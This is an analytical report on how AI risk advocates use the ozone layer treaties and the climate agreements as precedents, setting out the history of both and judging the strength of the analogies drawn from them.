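# Climate change and the ozone layer as chosen precedents in arguments about AI risk

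## The ozone and climate agreements, and what it means to cite a precedent

People who warn of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) often cite climate change and the depletion of the ozone layer as precedents. In both cases, gases that industry releases in one country spread through the atmosphere worldwide, and governments negotiated a loose framework convention first and binding limits later. Countries have phased out nearly all the chemicals that destroy ozone, and the layer is slowly recovering. But greenhouse gas emissions remain near record levels, and the planet is about to pass the stricter of the two temperature limits that governments adopted in 2015.

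An AI risk advocate is anyone, including a campaigner, a researcher or the head of an AI company, who argues publicly that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and that the world must act now. Advocates can take a warning from the climate record and encouragement from the ozone record. Whether that is a fair use of history depends partly on what happened in the two cases.

### The ozone agreements

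Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. A layer of it between roughly 15 and 30 kilometres up absorbs most of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and harms crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers then used in spray cans, refrigerators and solvents, were putting this layer at risk. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift upwards until ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then gives it up to a lone oxygen atom, and can repeat this cycle thousands of times. The hypothesis came from laboratory chemistry and calculation, and nobody had yet observed the ozone loss it predicted.

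American consumers reacted before their government did, and sales of spray cans in the United States fell sharply in the mid-1970s. In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs as propellants in most aerosols, but the ban did not cover refrigeration, foams or solvents. World production of CFCs dipped and then climbed again in the 1980s as those other uses grew.

Diplomacy moved more slowly. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, includes a short history of the negotiations in its *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). A conference of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted a plan of action in March 1977, and talks on a treaty opened in 1981. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to cooperate on monitoring, research and data but did not commit to any cuts. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin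 of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements of the "ozone hole", showing that a large part of the ozone over their Antarctic station now vanished every spring. Existing models had predicted only a gradual thinning because they left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in the very cold Antarctic stratosphere.

The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987, with 24 countries among its first signatories, and took effect in January 1989. In its modest first version, developed countries agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. They also agreed to freeze their use of three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries could increase their use during a grace period. According to the science of the time, halving CFC use would have slowed the build-up of chlorine in the stratosphere without reversing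 it.

A series of later decisions turned the Protocol into a phase-out. The parties used both ways of changing the treaty: amendments, which add new chemicals and need ratification, and adjustments, which tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list and take effect automatically.

- **1990, London.** The parties agreed to end CFC use altogether in developed countries by 2000, and added ten more CFCs and two solvents. They also set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra costs that developing countries incur in complying.
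- **1992, Copenhagen.** They brought the CFC deadline forward to 1996, added methyl bromide (a fumigant) and the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) that industry was adopting in place of CFCs, and agreed a procedure for dealing with countries that fail to comply.
- **1997, Montreal.** They required licences for imports and exports, partly to stop smuggling.
- **1999, Beijing.** They added another halon and extended the controls on HCFCs.
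- **2016, Kigali.** They extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do no harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases.

The Protocol now has 198 parties, which is every country in the UN system. *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), the Ozone Secretariat's briefing for the amendment's tenth anniversary, reports that 175 parties have ratified it, that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, and that the agreed cuts should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The ozone treaty has therefore become a climate treaty as well, so the two cases are not fully independent evidence.

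The parties still argue over money and data. In July 2026 the Protocol's technical panel put the Multilateral Fund's needs for 2027–2029 at between US$1.28 billion and US$1.76 billion. Several donor governments objected that the panel should have based its estimate on actual consumption and past spending. At their meeting in Kigali in November, the parties settled on US$695 million, nearly half of it unspent money carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They also asked for more analysis of HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, because the emissions countries report do not match atmospheric measurements.

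The record is very good on the central measure, the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances. The Secretariat's head, Megumi Seki, told the November meeting that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of them. The ozone itself will take much longer to recover, since CFCs already in the air last for decades. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), cites the official 2022 scientific assessment, which projects that if current policies hold, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The executive summary of the next assessment is already available on *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The full report is due at the end of the year, so the 2022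 dates are worth checking against the new assessment before quoting them.

Single years are a poor guide to this trend. At its worst in 2025, the Antarctic hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010, and WMO (2026) ranked it among the weakest since the early 1990s. In 2026 the hole was the seventh-largest by area in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex (the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica), which enlarged the region where ozone could be destroyed. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

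A less familiar problem is that the treaty exempts feedstocks, the ozone-depleting substances that factories convert into other products. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, challenged both assumptions. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), they found that feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that the share that escapes is nearer 3.6 per cent. At current rates, they expect these emissions to delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. That implies a starting date of 2066 for those latitudes, whereas the official date for most of the world is 2040, so it would be a mistake to add the seven years to 2040.

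### The climate agreements

The climate negotiations began with the same design. In 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which aimed to hold greenhouse gases below a dangerous level. As at Vienna, they accepted no binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol followed in 1997 and set binding targets for developed countries only, averaging about 5 per cent below 1990 emissions over the years 2008–2012. The United States, then the largest emitter, signed the protocol but never ratified it, and it took effect only in 2005.

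Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution, and is supposed to submit a stronger one every five years. Governments no longer negotiate each other's targets, and there is no penalty for missing a pledge. The common goal is to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures and to try to keep it to 1.5°C. Nearly every country joined. The United States left in November 2020, returned in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026.

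Each year UNEP compares what countries have promised with what the Paris goal would require. Desdemona Despair's blog post *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints the opening of the latest edition, from October 2026. World emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 50 per cent more than in 1990. UNEP concluded that it is no longer possible to stay within 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. In the best course still open, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100. For that, emissions would have to fall 45 per cent below their 2025 level by 2035. Countries' new pledges, if fully carried out, would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent.

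Projected warming has nevertheless come down. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, UNEP estimated that the pledges then available would lead to roughly 3 to 3.5°C of warming by the end of the century. The estimates in the last three editions of UNEP's report are lower.

| Edition of UNEP's report | Warming this century if countries keep their pledges | Warming on current policies |
|---|---|---|
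| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), and the 2.6°C for 2026 from Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Small changes in the table deserve some caution, since about 0.1°C of the improvement between 2024 and 2025 came from changes in UNEP's method, according to *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. In 2026 the projection based on current policies did not change, and the projection based on pledges went back up. Projected warming has probably fallen by between half a degree and a full degree since 2015, and UNEP gives the Paris Agreement a good part of the credit, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Solar and wind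 power have also grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts.

The usual summary, that ozone is the success and climate the failure, is right about the main result but leaves out a good deal. The first Montreal cuts were too weak to solve the problem, and ozone over the Antarctic will need another four decades to recover. The climate agreements have failed to bring emissions down, but projected warming is lower than it was in 2015. The causes of the difference, including the cost of substitutes and the number of producers, matter a great deal for drawing lessons about AI.

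### Precedents, analogies and base rates

In this report, a precedent is a past case that someone cites to support a claim about a present one. Unlike a legal precedent, which can bind a court, a precedent in public argument binds nobody, and its force depends on the reasoning that connects the two cases.

Citing a precedent is usually an argument by analogy: the new case shares certain features with the old one, so it will probably end the same way. The argument is good to the extent that the shared features helped cause the old outcome and no difference between the cases would prevent it from happening again. Having many features in common matters little if none of them affected the result.

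Suppose a builder tells a couple that their kitchen renovation will take six weeks. Their neighbour's took five months, because the cabinets arrived late and the electrician had by then moved on to another job. The neighbour's renovation is a precedent, and a useful one if the couple are ordering from the same supplier. They can learn from it that a renovation can take five months and one way that happens, but not how likely it is.

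For that, the couple need to know about more kitchens. They might ask twenty households that recently had the work done, and learn that twelve of the jobs took longer than ten weeks. The twenty renovations are a reference class, a set of past cases treated as similar enough to the present one to learn from. The base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome, here 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. It gives the couple a starting estimate, which they can adjust for what they know about their own kitchen.

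It is hard to decide which kitchens belong in the class. If only five of the twenty households moved the sink and the gas pipe, as this couple intend to, and four of those five jobs ran past ten weeks, the base rate becomes 80 per cent. That figure comes from more similar cases, but a different outcome in just one of them would have made it 60 or 100 per cent. A narrower class contains more similar cases but fewer of them, and no formula determines the right balance. The problem is worse for global treaties because there are far fewer of them to compare.

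### Fear from one case, hope from the other

Now suppose the couple know a second neighbour, whose kitchen was finished in five weeks. One partner wants to order the cabinets early, and mentions the first neighbour whenever the other suggests waiting. When the other loses heart and proposes dropping the plan, the same partner brings up the second neighbour. Both stories are true, but the listener may still feel that something is off, because the partner tells each one exactly when it is useful.

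An AI risk advocate might cite climate change to show the harm delay can do, and the ozone treaty to show that the world can act in time. Is it fair to use one case as a reason for fear and the other as a reason for hope? The same question applies to sceptics of AI risk, who choose their own precedents just as freely.

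## How AI risk advocates use climate change and ozone

Most advocates who cite climate change want to warn against delay or convey how large the danger from AI is. Those who cite the ozone treaty usually want to show that governments can agree to restrict a technology. Advocates also draw on each case for models of new international bodies. The warning and the encouragement mostly come from different people, so few advocates exactly match the partner in the kitchen example, who used both neighbours' stories.

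### A warning against delay

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the best-known version of the climate comparison in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit. He told the Guardian that the world had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change and was now living with the consequences. "We can't afford the same delay with AI," he said. Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* quotes his remarks at length.

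Some readers of Slashdot, a technology news forum, were skeptical. One wondered whether treating AI like the climate crisis meant ignoring it while the people most responsible campaigned against a solution. Others suspected the big AI companies wanted rules that would hold back smaller rivals.

In the same month, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 22 other academics and researchers drew a similar comparison in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023). Bengio and Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks, the technology behind current AI. The group thought AI might outperform people in many critical areas within that decade or the next, so society had to prepare for the largest risks well before they appeared. They wrote that the world had taken decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that "for AI, decades could be too long".

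Hassabis compared AI with climate change on the grounds that a slow response does harm in both cases. Bengio and colleagues added that AI moves faster than climate change. If they are right, an advocate can accept that the climate response was slow but survivable and still think an equally slow response to AI would be disastrous.

The contrast in speed predates the 2023 statements. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) likens global warming, at a few degrees over a century, to a "soft takeoff", the term for a gradual rise of AI to superhuman ability. The comparison implies that a sudden rise would leave less room for mistakes. The paper also argues that denial of human-caused warming led governments to delay action, and that denial of AI risk could have the same effect. This argument is harder to support than Hassabis's because it needs evidence that denial caused the delay. The cost of giving up fossil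 fuels is an obvious alternative explanation.

### Proof that governments can act together

PauseAI is a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its supporters often hear that an international agreement to do this is impossible. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* responds by listing eight past agreements and institutions as empirical evidence that a treaty could work. The first is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Six of the others concern weapons, outer space or nuclear technology, and the remaining one is a UN declaration against human cloning. Only the Montreal Protocol took a profitable everyday product off the market, which probably helps explain its appeal to people who want to restrain an industry.

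The Montreal Protocol also appears in the questions and answers published alongside the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, though not in the call itself. Campaigners launched the call at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state or government. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. Under the question of whether such red lines are possible, the organisers listed the protocol with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the cloning declaration and the High Seas Treaty.

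The campaigners wrote that cooperation on high-stakes risks is "entirely achievable" and that humanity has "consistently come together" when the consequences of inaction would be too severe. "Consistently" is a claim about how often countries succeed, which a list of successes cannot support. When a reader objected that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention, one campaigner replied that they knew about this weakness, had stressed enforcement and verification because of it, and would see whether they could add a caveat.

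Tristan Harris has helped bring the ozone case to a wide audience. He co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that became known for criticising social media and now works mainly on AI. In September 2025, Harris and his co-host Aza Raskin devoted an episode of their podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*, to the Montreal Protocol. Their guest on the episode, "The Crisis That United Humanity", was Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who went to Antarctica in the 1980s to find out why the ozone hole had formed.

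The hosts called the ozone case "kind of a blueprint", but they mainly wanted to challenge the belief that nobody can stop the race to build more powerful AI. They argued that this belief is self-fulfilling. If every company and government involved in the ozone problem had thought the damage was inevitable, nobody would have looked for other chemicals. On this view, the precedent is useful even if it is weak evidence about the odds of an AI treaty, because people won't try unless they think success is possible.

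They were also interested in the Kigali Amendment of 2016 because Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had worked on it together when the United States and China were already becoming rivals. They took the ozone story as evidence against a view they often hear about AI, that governments will do nothing until a catastrophe forces them to.

Harris has kept using the example. In November 2025 he was the guest on The Diary Of A CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025). According to a summary in StationLM's *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett*, he offered the Montreal Protocol and nuclear non-proliferation as precedents for international coordination on AI. In a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, he began instead with an imagined future in which American and Chinese researchers had shared their evidence that AI could go rogue,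 and their governments had signed an agreement.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), is more careful about what such examples prove. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) presented a draft treaty of 16 articles and cited nuclear arms control, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol. He said that "the things being proposed in this treaty have been done before to some extent", but warned his audience not to conclude that such a treaty would be normal or easy. He cited the examples only to counter the idea that regulating AI development is crazy, and he listed differences between the cases, including the much smaller market for CFCs.

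People who worry about AI admired the ozone treaty before any of these statements were made. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, had already given its annual award to Solomon and Stephen Andersen for their contributions to the Montreal Protocol. The two talked about the award on StarTalk's *Cosmic Queries in the O-zone*, where the lessons discussed were for climate change.

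Hassabis has also used climate change as evidence that international cooperation on AI will be difficult. In February 2025 he attended the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint statement. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, he said that rules for AI would work only if most nations agreed to them, which seemed very hard for the world to do: "Just look at climate. There seems to be less cooperation."

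He can consistently say that the world must not repeat the climate delay and that it probably will. But his two remarks show a problem with using climate change as a warning. Its history makes delay look both harmful and likely, so a listener may conclude that an AI treaty is hopeless. Advocates therefore have good reason to want a second example that ended better.

In 2026 several AI risk advocates chose nuclear weapons as their precedent. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) mentioned neither ozone nor climate change. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argued that advanced AI resembles nuclear weapons because both need a large industrial process that outsiders can trace. One Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced chips, one Dutch company builds the machines for making them, and satellites can see the data centres. Miotti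 also pointed out that people once thought nuclear non-proliferation politically impossible, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) made a similar argument in September in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to lead the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The summary of their essay reads, "We have governed global risks before," and gives nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as the examples.

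### A model for an institution

Besides warning about delay in October 2023, Hassabis proposed that the world begin with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body through which scientists assess climate research for governments. The next step would be an international AI safety laboratory modelled on the particle physics centre CERN. Eventually there might be an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. He added that none of the analogies people use for AI regulation was "directly applicable".

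Hassabis took the IPCC as a model from a case he had just described as a failure. The IPCC dates from 1988, so most of the delay he regretted happened while it was at work. His proposal still makes sense if such a panel's job is to settle what the evidence shows and other bodies have to act on it, which is presumably why he wanted to build up from there. The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggested that it publish a brief on which red lines would be clear enough to verify.

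On Your Undivided Attention, Solomon described the ozone treaty's advisory panels. One group of experts reported on the science and another on technology, including what could replace a CFC in a refrigerator and how well it would work. A third looked at effects and costs, such as how much skin cancer to expect and what alternatives would cost. Harris saw a parallel with AI, where companies share little information and experts lack even a common vocabulary for the risks. He suggested that a "Montreal Protocol for AI" might form around the need for shared information and vocabulary.

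The podcast also presented the treaty as a design that governments can extend. They can start with a modest agreement, keep experts and officials talking, and tighten the rules as technology improves. One host wondered how many "first step treaties" the world was missing on other problems.

Scher uses the ozone treaty to help show that a ban is thinkable, but he took the detailed design of his draft from arms control. The draft would set up an international agency with a name and role borrowed from the IAEA, and it would let countries demand inspections of suspicious sites, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

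### A measure of size and urgency

Some comparisons with climate change are about how much attention AI deserves. Hinton made one in May 2023, soon after he left Google to speak freely about AI. *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) reports that he did not want to devalue climate change but thought AI "might end up being more urgent". He also said that the remedy for climate change was clearly to stop burning carbon, whereas with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". He called a pause in AI development "utterly unrealistic", because China would carry on if the United States stopped.

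*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) gives further reasons why the two threats are hard to rank. Climate change may be catastrophic without causing extinction, and human-level AI could arrive before the worst warming. Both points favour putting AI first. But scientists can measure and predict the climate more confidently than anyone can predict AI, and the survey suggests this may explain why people perceive the two risks differently.

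By October 2026 the comparison was common. The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) describes both threats as frightening and human-made, and says one of them has raced to the front of the global conversation. In the same month, two writers known for their work on environmental questions turned to AI. In *A human environmentalism*, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben (2026) still called the greenhouse effect "by far the biggest threat" to the world he was born into, but he also reported that serious people, many of them from inside the AI companies, see a real chance that AI will kill most or all of humanity. He thought this was a good reason to "pull the plug" if that is still possible. Steffen, in *Is AI digital coal?*, asked whether experience of thinking ahead about the climate could guide people through what he called the AI crisis.

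McKibben has spent most of his career on climate change and ranks it first among his concerns, but he also wants to stop AI. His essay is some evidence against the idea that advocates cite climate change only for its prestige.

### How often the two precedents appear together

Nobody seems to have counted how often advocates cite climate change, ozone or both. A dozen examples can't show how common this is, since anyone who searches for these two precedents will find texts that contain them. The examples do show that the pairing is not easy to find among prominent advocates. A dash in the table means that the remarks or list of examples in question do not mention the precedent.

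| Source | Climate change | Ozone treaty | Other hopeful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023 (Daniel) | Measure of urgency | – | – |
| Hassabis, October 2023 (Slashdot) | Warning, and the IPCC as a model | – | CERN, IAEA |
| Bengio and colleagues, October 2023 | Warning | – | Regulation of medicines, finance and nuclear energy |
| Hassabis, February 2025 (Axios) | Sign that cooperation is hard | – | – |
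| PauseAI | – | Proof of possibility | Seven, mostly on weapons |
| Scher, August 2025 | – | Proof of possibility | Arms control |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | In a reader's comment only | Proof of possibility | Four other agreements |
| Your Undivided Attention, September 2025 | Partial success | Proof of possibility, and a model | Action on smog, leaded petrol and DDT |
| Miotti, June 2026 | – | – | Nuclear non-proliferation |

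Only the podcast discusses both cases at any length, and Solomon was the one who connected them. She said the ozone negotiators had begun with little more than a hope of later cuts, and "that's the same kind of thing that started" the UN climate convention. Near the end, she spoke of "unbelievable progress" on climate change because expected warming by 2100 had fallen from about four degrees to about three. She treated climate change as a second, less complete reason for hope. She also told the hosts that she was not an expert on AI.

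On the page that carries the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the organisers cite ozone as a hopeful precedent, and a reader's comment cites climate change as a warning. The reader wrote that governments had seen what chemical, biological and nuclear weapons could do before banning them. Without such evidence for AI, the reader feared "a risk of incremental disaster like we're seeing with climate change policies".

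Bengio and Hinton come closest to using both precedents. Their 2023 paper contains the climate warning, and in 2025 they and at least two of their co-authors signed the call for red lines. But the documents are two years apart, and the ozone example appears in the organisers' answers, which the signatories did not necessarily endorse. A post by a writer named Schwab clearly pairs the two cases, but an online forum rejected it as machine-written, so it is poor evidence of what advocates say.

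It is easier to find arguments that take the warning from one precedent and the encouragement from another, as in the kitchen example, but use something other than ozone for the encouragement. Bengio and colleagues used climate change to show the danger of waiting, and a few pages later cited medicines, finance and nuclear energy to show that societies can govern risky technologies. In one interview, Hassabis discussed the delay on climate change and then turned to institutions he wanted to imitate.

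Another worry is that the lists of treaties contain only agreements that their compilers consider successes. PauseAI considers the possibility that AI resembles a problem on which countries failed to agree, and answers that everything that ever happened had a first time. That is true, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed, and the page lists none of them.

### How the Montreal story improves in the retelling

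The ozone treaty is impressive, but advocates often exaggerate it. The clearest example is the Center for Humane Technology's web page for its podcast episode *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025). According to the page, representatives of "all 198 UN member nations" came to Montreal two years after the discovery of the ozone hole and signed an agreement to phase out the chemicals responsible.

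Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, when the UN had 159 members, compared with 193 now. The protocol now has 198 parties, including the European Union, but took more than two decades to reach that total. The original version did not require a phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals.

In the episode, Harris spoke of 190 countries coming together. A correction at the foot of the page makes the error worse by changing the number of signatories to 198. Solomon gave almost exactly the right figure in the same recording, when she recalled an initial group of "some 25 countries".

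PauseAI similarly compresses the history. It credits the Protocol with banning CFC production in all 197 countries, but the ban came only with later decisions. The podcast hosts also said that, as far as they knew, the Protocol was the only UN treaty that every country had ratified. The UN climate convention also had 198 parties when the episode came out, so universal membership is not unique to the ozone treaty.

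The claim about foresight fits the American response of the 1970s, but governments signed the Montreal Protocol only after scientists had reported the ozone hole. They acted before most of the harm to people, but well after the first visible damage to the ozone layer.

Solomon herself, by contrast, understated the original Protocol's commitments. She described it as a freeze on production with only a hope of future cuts, leaving out the promise to halve CFC use. This makes a modest start look even more modest, which fits her lesson that negotiators should start slowly.

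People easily make these mistakes when they summarize forty years in a sentence, but the mistakes affect what a listener will expect of an AI treaty. Someone who believes that 198 countries agreed to a phase-out at a single meeting may well dismiss an agreement among two dozen countries to accept partial limits, which is how the Montreal Protocol began.

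## What a single precedent can and cannot show

Few advocates cite climate change and ozone together, but the lessons drawn from them can be combined into one argument. Writing out its steps makes it easier to test.

1. Governments acted late on climate change, and serious harm followed.
2. Governments acted early on ozone, and the harm was limited.
3. AI resembles both problems in the respects that mattered.
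4. Therefore the world should act early on AI, and it can.

The conclusion makes two claims. "Should" comes mainly from climate change and "can" from ozone, and both depend on the resemblance to AI.

### Late on climate, early on ozone

"Late" fits climate policy reasonably well. Scientists were studying greenhouse gases in the nineteenth century and have tracked carbon dioxide in the air since 1958, but the problem reached the international agenda only in 1992, according to the sociologist Reiner Grundmann's *Ozone and climate governance* (2018). The delay clearly did harm because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, so each year's emissions add to earlier ones. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at the current level raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

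Climate policy has had some effect. The UNEP summary that Desdemona Despair reprinted also cites evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and it notes that fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago.

"Early" is harder to defend for ozone. It describes the American aerosol ban of 1978 better than the 1987 treaty, since IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits the discovery of the ozone hole with spurring governments to control CFCs. The political response was swift, as Grundmann says, given that serious research on stratospheric ozone began only in the early 1970s, but the damage over Antarctica was already severe by 1987.

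A month after the Montreal Protocol was signed, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1987) wrote that humanity had for once acted to prevent an environmental catastrophe instead of trying to repair one. But in the same column she reported that researchers in Antarctica were finding the worst ozone loss yet, and that chlorine in the atmosphere would probably rise by another 25 per cent even if every country complied.

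Whether the harm was "limited" depends on the comparison. *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol* estimates that the treaty prevented 2.5°C of extra warming. CFCs acting as greenhouse gases would have caused 1.7°C of this, and the other 0.8°C would have come from carbon dioxide that plants damaged by ultraviolet light failed to absorb. This large benefit is relative to a world with no treaty, whereas people who call climate policy a failure usually compare it with what faster action would have achieved. A fair assessment would make both comparisons for the ozone treaty and for climate policy.

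| | Compared with faster action | Compared with weaker action or none |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Warming is about to pass 1.5°C | Projected warming has probably fallen by half a degree to a full degree since 2015, partly because of policy |
| Ozone | A hole still opens over Antarctica every spring and should keep doing so until the 2060s | The world has avoided an estimated 2.5°C of warming and a great deal of ultraviolet radiation |

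Ozone policy did better than climate policy on either comparison, so the usual ranking is right. But recording one case as a "yes" and the other as a "no" discards most of the information in the table, and two cases provide little information to begin with.

### What AI has to share with them

These arguments depend mostly on the claim that AI resembles climate change and ozone depletion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reviews philosophers' attempts to work out when a resemblance justifies a conclusion.

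Counting similarities does not show how well a precedent supports a conclusion, because some similarities weaken that support. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica resembles present-day Mars more than it resembles the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer. Yet the older Mars is the better candidate for life, because the Antarctic microbes survive despite the cold.

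Advocates can make the same mistake with treaties. The makers of CFCs resisted regulation, and AI companies may do so too. The ozone case shows that governments can sometimes overcome such resistance, but opposition from a powerful industry does not make an AI treaty more likely.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test in 1966. A good analogy needed observable similarities between the two cases, which she called horizontal relations. The relations between features within each case, which she called vertical, had to be causal, with no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the new case. Finally, the analogy failed if anyone had shown that the new case lacked an essential property or causal relation of the old one. For example, physicists once modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid. In Hesse's view, the analogy became unacceptable when they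 discovered that heat is not conserved, since conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

Paul Bartha, another philosopher, thinks Hesse was broadly right but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction, but the prediction was reasonable to test. Bartha also objects that a difference can be essential to one argument and irrelevant to another.

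His own theory has two conditions. The first, "prior association", is a clear connection in the old case between the shared features and the outcome. The second, "potential for generalization", is reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it. The features that AI shares with climate change or ozone therefore have to be the ones that produced the outcome.

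The warning drawn from climate change depends on accumulation. Carbon dioxide lingers, so delay leaves a larger problem that is harder to undo. Some features of AI might have a similar effect. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall the copies, and businesses that come to depend on AI will find it costly to give up. But if most harmful systems can be withdrawn, as faulty cars can, waiting will do much less harm. Bengio and colleagues gave a different reason for haste, that AI may develop faster than societies can respond. That claim needs evidence from AI itself, because the history of a slow problem like global warming cannot establish it.

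Grundmann points out that ozone-depleting chemicals also last for decades and accumulate, so an advocate could take the warning from ozone too. Factories kept making CFCs for more than a decade between the first hypothesis and the first treaty, and the resulting chlorine will remain in the atmosphere for most of this century. The ozone case includes both a harmful delay and an effective agreement, so an advocate does not strictly need climate change for either lesson.

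The ozone agreement is encouraging for AI only to the extent that whatever enabled governments to agree also applies to AI. The small number of producers and the cheap substitutes are obvious candidates. In the interview that Daniel reported, Hinton said that the remedy for AI is unclear. This may be a critical difference, because negotiators at Montreal could at least name the chemicals they wanted to cut.

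Grundmann doubts that the ozone treaty is a good model even for climate policy, because he considers the two problems profoundly different and only superficially alike. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also concludes that the treaty's lessons do not transfer easily to climate change. Both problems involve long-lived gases in the atmosphere, so if the lessons transfer badly between them, an advocate can hardly assume that they transfer to software.

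The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general theory of analogy can work. He thinks each good analogy rests on particular facts about the cases. Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing sunlight and inferred that they were mountain tops. He was right because light and shadow behave the same way on the moon as on Earth, and Norton sees no need for a further rule. This is a serious challenge to Bartha's project, but it makes little difference here because, on either view, the advocate has to find out how AI works and how governments and companies deal with it.

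### Possibility, warning and forecast

How closely AI must resemble climate change or ozone depletion depends on what the advocate wants to conclude. The table defines the claims people most often support with a precedent.

| Claim | What the speaker asserts | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility claim | Something can happen | One true case of the same kind | Governments can agree to give up a profitable technology |
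| Warning claim | A course of action leads to harm | A cause that produced the harm before and also operates in the new case | Waiting to regulate AI will make it more dangerous |
| Forecasting claim | An outcome is likely or unlikely | A reference class and a base rate | Governments will probably agree on limits for AI in time |

A single precedent most easily supports a claim that something is possible. The Montreal Protocol, for example, is enough to refute the claim that governments never agree to give up a profitable product, however many other negotiations have failed. Scher used the ozone treaty in roughly this way.

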